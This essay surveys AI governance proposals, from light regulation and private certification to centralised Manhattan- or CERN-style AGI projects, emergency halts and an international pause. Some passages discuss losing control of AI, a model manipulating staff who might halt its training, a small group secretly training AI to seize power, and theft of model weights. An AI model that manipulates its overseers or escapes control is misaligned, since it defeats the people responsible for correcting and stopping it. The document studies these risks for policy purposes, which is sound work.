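Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, thinks public agencies should do little for now. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he argued that people should generally be free to try new technologies, with courts and existing law dealing with harms as they arise. He has since applied this view to AI, favouring flexible standards over a new licensing agency. His best argument is that the harm from excessive caution is invisible. If a rule delays a medical discovery by two years, the patients who die in the meantime will never know that the rule was responsible. He could add that dealing with the Hugging Face attack requires no new agency, since hacking is already illegal and the victim can sue.

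Liability works for moderate harms, but not for disasters so large that the company couldn't pay the damages. Thierer can fairly reply that speculation about disasters could justify almost any restriction. But the law can require companies to disclose incidents and admit investigators without restricting what they build.

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, proposed in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the government authorise private bodies to certify developers. Developers that chose to take part would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. Private bodies can hire experts at market salaries and revise a standard in weeks. The legal protection would also give developers a reason to volunteer that California's final law appears to lack.

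Protecting certified developers from liability also weakens their incentive to prevent harm. Suppose misuse costs a developer $50 million a year in damages, and a $20 million safeguard would halve that. Without protection, the developer saves $25 million in damages by buying the safeguard, so it buys it. With protection, it saves nothing and will buy the safeguard only if its certifier insists. Ball answers that the government could withdraw authorisation from a lax certifier. But recognising laxity takes much of the expertise that the government was hoping to leave to the private sector.

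*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposes compulsory private regulation. The government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them, and every AI company has to buy the services of one. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, so officials don't have to keep up with every technical change. A careless company can't opt out, which is an advantage over Ball's scheme and the White House accord.

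Hadfield and Clark's scheme depends, however, on the government being able to see the outcomes. Suppose the government wants the yearly chance of catastrophe to stay below 1 in 10,000, and one private regulator allows its clients a risk of 1 in 1,000. After ten years, there is a 99% chance that no catastrophe has occurred and the lax regulator's record looks perfect. Its clients will have spent less on safety, so it may have won customers from stricter rivals. The scheme is better suited to frequent, measurable harms, such as fraud or privacy breaches. For rare disasters, the government would have to inspect the private regulators' methods as well as their results.

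All three private approaches therefore need a government that understands AI well enough to notice when they fail. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, would have governments build that capacity before committing to detailed rules. There is a strong case for this order, because staff who understand the technology remain useful when it changes, while a detailed rule may not. Rules written in 2023 would probably have focused on chatbots, and few legislators would have thought to regulate 1,200 agents organising themselves on a message board.

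Winter and Bullock's order, in which agencies build capacity before they get legal authority, risks leaving them without that authority. Britain, for example, has built a well-funded institute that still has to ask companies for access. Capacity and authority may be easier to build together, because an agency learns a great deal by using legal powers that make companies send it information and answer its questions. Building capacity first makes the most sense for complicated safety standards and the least for powers to obtain information.

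Others want binding public rules now. Henry Papadatos, who runs the safety organisation SaferAI, told Curi that what companies disclose is useful but rests "on their goodwill", which he thinks is not enough. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by The Straits Times, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. That shows demand for action, but not which rules would work. The accord also shows the limits of voluntary promises, since a signatory can hire a weak auditor, ignore its report and face no legal penalty.

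The main difficulty is measurement. If nobody can reliably test whether a model might escape control, a law that requires companies to pass such a test will reward whichever company is best at passing it. Legislators could lock a bad test into law and give the public false confidence. But a law could also set rules that don't depend on mature tests. It could require companies to keep their agents' logs, report serious incidents within days, protect employees who raise concerns, and let investigators choose which dates and documents to examine. Under such a law, METR would still have needed help to read 1,300 transcripts, but OpenAI could not have excluded the months before the attack from the investigation.

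## Proposals for a single government-led AI project

Under an audit law, private companies still decide what to build. Some people want a government to make that decision, either by running one project in place of the competing companies or by taking control of the companies. Most of their proposals concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at all intellectual work.

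### Who would own, run and oversee it

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body to Congress, called for a race to build advanced AI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project (Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). The commission wanted the government to give long contracts to leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, so private firms would have done much of the work. It did not settle who would own the resulting AI.

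A president might be able to start such a project without buying the companies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how the government could use the Defense Production Act, which lets it make companies accept contracts for national defence. The government could also use the act to claim the computing power that anyone else would need to train a frontier model, effectively banning rival projects. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that this would work without approval from Congress or the courts.

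Other proposals take CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, as their model, but their designs differ widely. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a laboratory to develop advanced AI. Its member states would own it, share the benefits and ban advanced AI development everywhere else in the world. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed a milder version in *Building CERN for AI* (2025), a European laboratory that would work alongside private companies and cost roughly €30 billion to €35 billion in its first three years. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership between companies and allied governments.

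A government could also take over existing companies. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders published a bill that would give the public half of every large AI business, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Companies with more than $200 million in annual sales would pay a one-time tax in shares, which would go into a public fund. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman argues for confiscating the companies outright.

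| | Owner | Who would run it | Who would oversee it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan-style project (the commission) | Left open | Companies under government contract | The president and Congress |
| CERN-style monopoly (Hausenloy and colleagues) | Member states | The laboratory's staff | Representatives of the member states |
| Public stake (Sanders) | Half a public fund, half private shareholders | The existing companies | A seven-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate |

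Sanders wants the board to be able to stop developments that would harm the public. Half the votes could block a shareholders' resolution. But managers don't normally ask shareholders before training or releasing a model, so the board would have to act through the directors it helped to elect.

The board would also have a conflict of interest, because delaying a dangerous but profitable model would put at risk the $1,000 a year that Sanders expects each person to receive at first. Cappelletti (2026), in *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI*, reports that Sanders estimates the fund would hold nearly $7 trillion. It could spend 5% of its value each year, or about $350 billion. Since the fund could not sell shares, that money would have to come from dividends. Private shareholders would receive the same amount, so the companies would have to pay out about $700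 billion a year. Sanders concedes that many of them don't yet make a profit.

The bill is unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress, though President Trump has a similar idea. He said in June that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Adam Thierer, who prefers to leave new technology to markets and courts, opposes all such plans. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, he observes that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for political control, always on grounds such as safety, security and jobs. That history is a reason to be suspicious of such calls, but it doesn't show that they are wrong this time.

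### One Western project or several?

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, examines what would change if all Western AGI development merged into one project. Forethought calls it a rough note and invites disagreement.

#### Racing between companies

With only one project, nobody would have to skip a safety test because a Western rival might release a model first. A single project would also reduce the unilateralist's curse, because fewer people could wrongly release something dangerous on their own.

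Forethought expects the benefit of a single project to be smaller than it looks. Teams inside one project may still compete, and regulation could slow down several companies without merging them. Competition can also improve safety, because companies have reasons to expose faults in each other's models and publish safety research. They also have reason to build safer products if customers can tell the difference. But customers can't judge the chance of a rare catastrophe, so competition is more likely to make chatbots reliable than to prevent disasters. Forethought also acknowledges that good regulation may never come, and the White House's choice of a voluntary accord has strengthened that doubt.

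#### Racing with China

A country with a long lead has time to stop and test its AI before going on. Pooling all Western computing power would lengthen the American lead, so it might reduce the pressure to race.

But China could respond by merging its own projects. Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead, and merging its projects brings its AGI forward by six months, extending the lead to 18 months. If China then merges its projects and gains eight months, the lead shrinks to 10 months, and both countries reach AGI sooner than they otherwise would have.

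Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas might also slow the American project, and China might try to hold it back, for example by blockading Taiwan. Leaders who justify the project as a way to beat China will also find it hard to pause at the most dangerous moment, however large their lead. Forethought can't say whether the project would increase or reduce racing overall.

#### Concentration of power

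A single project would have far more power than any one company has in a competitive market, and it would work closely with the government. Nobody outside it would have comparable systems, and few would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing. People might lose access to the best AI, because the project would have no competitor pushing it to sell. In the worst case, a small group could secretly train the AI to obey them and use it to take permanent control of the country.

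Gibbons points out that the American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and that the heads of AI companies also make decisions alone that could eventually harm millions of people. A national project could move those AI decisions from several executives to a single president.

Good design could reduce the danger. Many companies could adapt the project's models and sell them, and a law could stop the project from lobbying or investing in the media. Forethought regards these protections as weaker than competition, because a government can drop a rule it no longer likes, while a company with rivals has to keep selling good products to survive.

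#### Security against theft

A trained model is a large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who steals them can run the model. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report that found companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing weights unless the government helps.

A single project would have fewer systems to secure and more money to secure them. If each of three companies independently has a 10% chance per year of having its model weights stolen, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^3, or about 27%. A single project with the same 10% risk would be much safer. But it would also be a more tempting target, and if heavier attacks raised its risk to 30%, the merger would make theft slightly more likely. Without merging the companies, the government could still help protect them or require them to protect themselves.

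#### What Forethought concludes

Forethought concludes most firmly that nobody should be confident that centralising AI development would be good. Its best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. It lists several ways this guess could be wrong, for example if only a single project can be made secure enough, or if China could not speed up as much as the United States.

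It also rejects the claim that one project is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both still make money.

Whether there is one project or several probably matters less than how well the arrangement is set up. Forethought suggests two compromises. A central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share models almost as good as its best with private companies. Or several companies could keep developing models, but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable one. The second option would let a government stop dangerous work without making it responsible for building anything, which would avoid much of the concentration of power.

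### Emergency brakes for a central project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to centralise. She asks how to make a government project safer if one happens, and she proposes seven safety features, including a way for junior staff to stop work:

1. A member of the technical staff who suspects an extreme and imminent danger asks a designated colleague to halt the training run.
2. That colleague, who has no contact with the model and so can't be manipulated by it, carries out the halt.
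3. Within about an hour, the person who asked for it sends a justification to the compliance and risk-monitoring teams. If they find the threat credible, it goes to the project's board and a senior official within several more hours.
4. The board decides whether to resume. To continue, the technical teams must present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that going on is safe enough.

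Staff could halt the project, much as anyone on a Toyota production line can stop the line. Some might abuse this power to sabotage the project, but they could only delay it briefly, because a longer halt would need approval from more senior people.

Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, an act of Congress would give the board binding authority. The board would consist mainly of civilian experts, and technical teams would need approval from a supermajority of it before training a larger model, using a new one inside the project, or giving a model access to more systems. It would not decide how to use AI against other countries. She contrasts the board with the Interim Committee of 1945, which advised the president on nuclear energy. Four physicists advised that committee, but they were not full members and the committee could ignore their advice.

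She also wants an internal audit team with deep knowledge of AI, possibly under its own inspector general. A separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage. Its members would not help manage the risk, so they would have less reason to play it down.

Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for a model much more advanced than today's. If the board applied its own standard strictly, it would probably have to stop the project, perhaps for years. With a single American project, there would be no risk of a careless American company overtaking it, but China still might. A board that voted to stop would be going against the main reason for creating the project.

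The proposal also leaves out concentration of power, the danger Forethought considers decisive, because Hastings-Woodhouse treats it as outside her scope. Few of these features depend on public ownership. Congress could require private developers to let junior staff halt a training run and give an outside board the power to refuse permission for the next one.

### The case for a coordinated halt

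Barnett and Scher (2025), two researchers at MIRI, think a national race to AGI would be unacceptably dangerous. Their paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* compares four possible futures and rates the risks of each.

| | Losing control of AI | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or other harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internationally coordinated halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
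| Private development with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries deter each other by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are subjective judgements. Even Barnett and Scher, who are far more worried about AI than most people, don't think a national project would be clearly safer than private companies. They expect such a project to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists but also to start an arms race.

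The plan has two stages. Governments would first build an "off switch", the laws, institutions and technology needed to stop dangerous AI work everywhere. Later they would use it to halt frontier development until researchers could show that continuing was safe, which might take decades. One can support the first stage without accepting the second, because the ability to stop AI work would also help against terrorism or in a military crisis.

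*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training, ban research that brings superintelligence closer, and check that members comply. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for this does not yet exist.

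Checking compliance would be easiest at first, since training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips and large data centres are hard to hide. It would become harder as training methods improved. If a model needs 100,000 chips today and the number halves every year, it will need only about 3,000 in five years. That is one reason to restrict research as well as training, although governments would find research much harder to monitor than chips.

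Much of the disagreement between Forethought and MIRI comes from different estimates of the risk of disaster from AI with the wrong goals. The Forethought researchers put that risk below 10%, so they worry more about a dictatorship that uses obedient AI. Barnett and Scher at MIRI expect people to lose control of AI by default. If they are right, the number of projects matters much less, because the first superintelligent AI would probably lead to catastrophe whether one project or five were trying to build it.

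A halt would require more government power than most of the other proposals would, but governments would use that power to enforce a limit, so they would not have to be good at building AI.

### The Manhattan Project and CERN as models

The Manhattan Project cost about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945, or roughly $35 billion in 2026 prices. More than 80% of that went to the sites in Tennessee and Washington state that made uranium and plutonium for the bombs, and about 4% went to the Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists designed them.

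The US Army ran the Manhattan Project, but firms and universities did most of the work. The chemical company DuPont built and operated the plutonium reactors for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Union Carbide ran one of the uranium plants, and the University of California managed Los Alamos under contract. Although the project had one goal and one funder, it pursued several ways of enriching uranium and two bomb designs, because nobody knew in advance which would work.

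The Manhattan Project's record is less encouraging on security and on willingness to stop. Klaus Fuchs and others at Los Alamos passed secrets to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy of an American bomb in 1949. Many of the scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near one, yet the work continued, and Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left for reasons of conscience. This gives some reason to doubt that a future AI project would stop when the facts change.

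The Army also had a much clearer goal than making AI safe. The test in New Mexico in July 1945 showed at once that the bomb worked, whereas no single test can show that an AI system will stay under control. Before the test, physicists used known physics to calculate that a nuclear explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere, but AI researchers have no theory of comparable strength.

European governments founded CERN in 1954 and fund it roughly in proportion to their national incomes, at somewhat over a billion Swiss francs a year. Its largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, cost between 4 and 5 billion francs. Private firms made many of the collider's parts, including the main magnets. CERN employs a few thousand people, and more than 10,000 visiting scientists, mostly from universities, use its machines.

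CERN is a poor model for an AI monopoly. No company wanted to build a rival collider, so CERN never had to persuade anyone to stop. Its founding treaty also rules out military work and requires it to publish its results, while a laboratory that built the world's most powerful AI would have to keep the weights secret. CERN would be a better model for a shared safety research laboratory, since every developer could use the published results.

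### The money and skills a state would need

Private companies now spend far more than either project did. According to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026), Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together they plan to spend up to $740 billion, which equals the cost of the Manhattan Project about every 17 days. This total overstates the cost of developing frontier models, because some of the money will pay for ordinary cloud computing and other business.

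The American government could afford a very large project. At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost about 0.4% of the country's economic output, equivalent to around $130 billion a year now. Matching the four companies' spending, however, would take about a tenth of the federal budget, even without the overruns common on large public projects. Hiring or requisitioning existing data centres would be cheaper, and a laboratory that only studied safety would cost much less.

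Skilled people may be harder to get than money. Most federal salaries are capped below $200,000 a year, while AI companies have offered a few researchers tens of millions. The Manhattan Project avoided this sort of problem by keeping most of its staff on contractors' payrolls. An AI project could do the same, but companies would then do the work, and officials would need enough expertise to challenge them, as NASA did with Boeing. Seizing a company's computers and model weights would not solve the problem either, because the government can't easily make the researchers stay.

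### What governments have started

The closest thing the United States has to a single government-led AI project is the Genesis Mission, led by the Department of Energy. The White House launched it in November 2025 and compared it to the Manhattan Project. It aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (Department of Energy, 2026) reports that it had 297 projects by October 2026.

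*1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that around 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to Genesis, and companies have promised another $2.5 billion. The companies' share is largely computing time and access to their models. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia among the contributors. So despite the comparison with the Manhattan Project, Genesis has not centralised AI development. The government mostly uses AI that competing companies build, and it relies on their voluntary contributions.

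Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. In November, a Senate committee proposed capping Genesis work in three of the department's offices at about $468 million. The four technology companies plan to spend that much in less than six hours. As of 23 November, Congress had not passed a budget for 2027, and the department's temporary funding was due to run out on 11 December. Darío Gil, who leads Genesis, says that a shortage of money is limiting its impact. Zhang reports that he also denies diverting funds from other research to pay for it.

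European governments have gone further towards a laboratory of their own. In 2024, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke favourably of a €100 billion "CERN for AI". Seven countries launched a much smaller project, the European Future AI Lab (EFAI), in Paris on 2 December 2026. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) presents it as a public-private venture in "sovereign AI research". It will be a non-profit with publicly funded computing time and €800 million of private pledges over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at over €1 billion and expects work to begin in the second quarter of 2027.

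The European Union is also paying for computing power. In July it invited bids to build seven "gigafactories" for training AI, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). In November it announced plans to invest €50 billion in AI and quantum computing, according to CNA's *EU plans 50 billion euro investment in AI, quantum computing* (2026).

The governments behind EFAI want to depend less on American and Chinese companies. That aim is reasonable, but it is different from making AI safe. EFAI will have no power to restrain other developers, and if it succeeds in building frontier models, it will become another competitor in the race.
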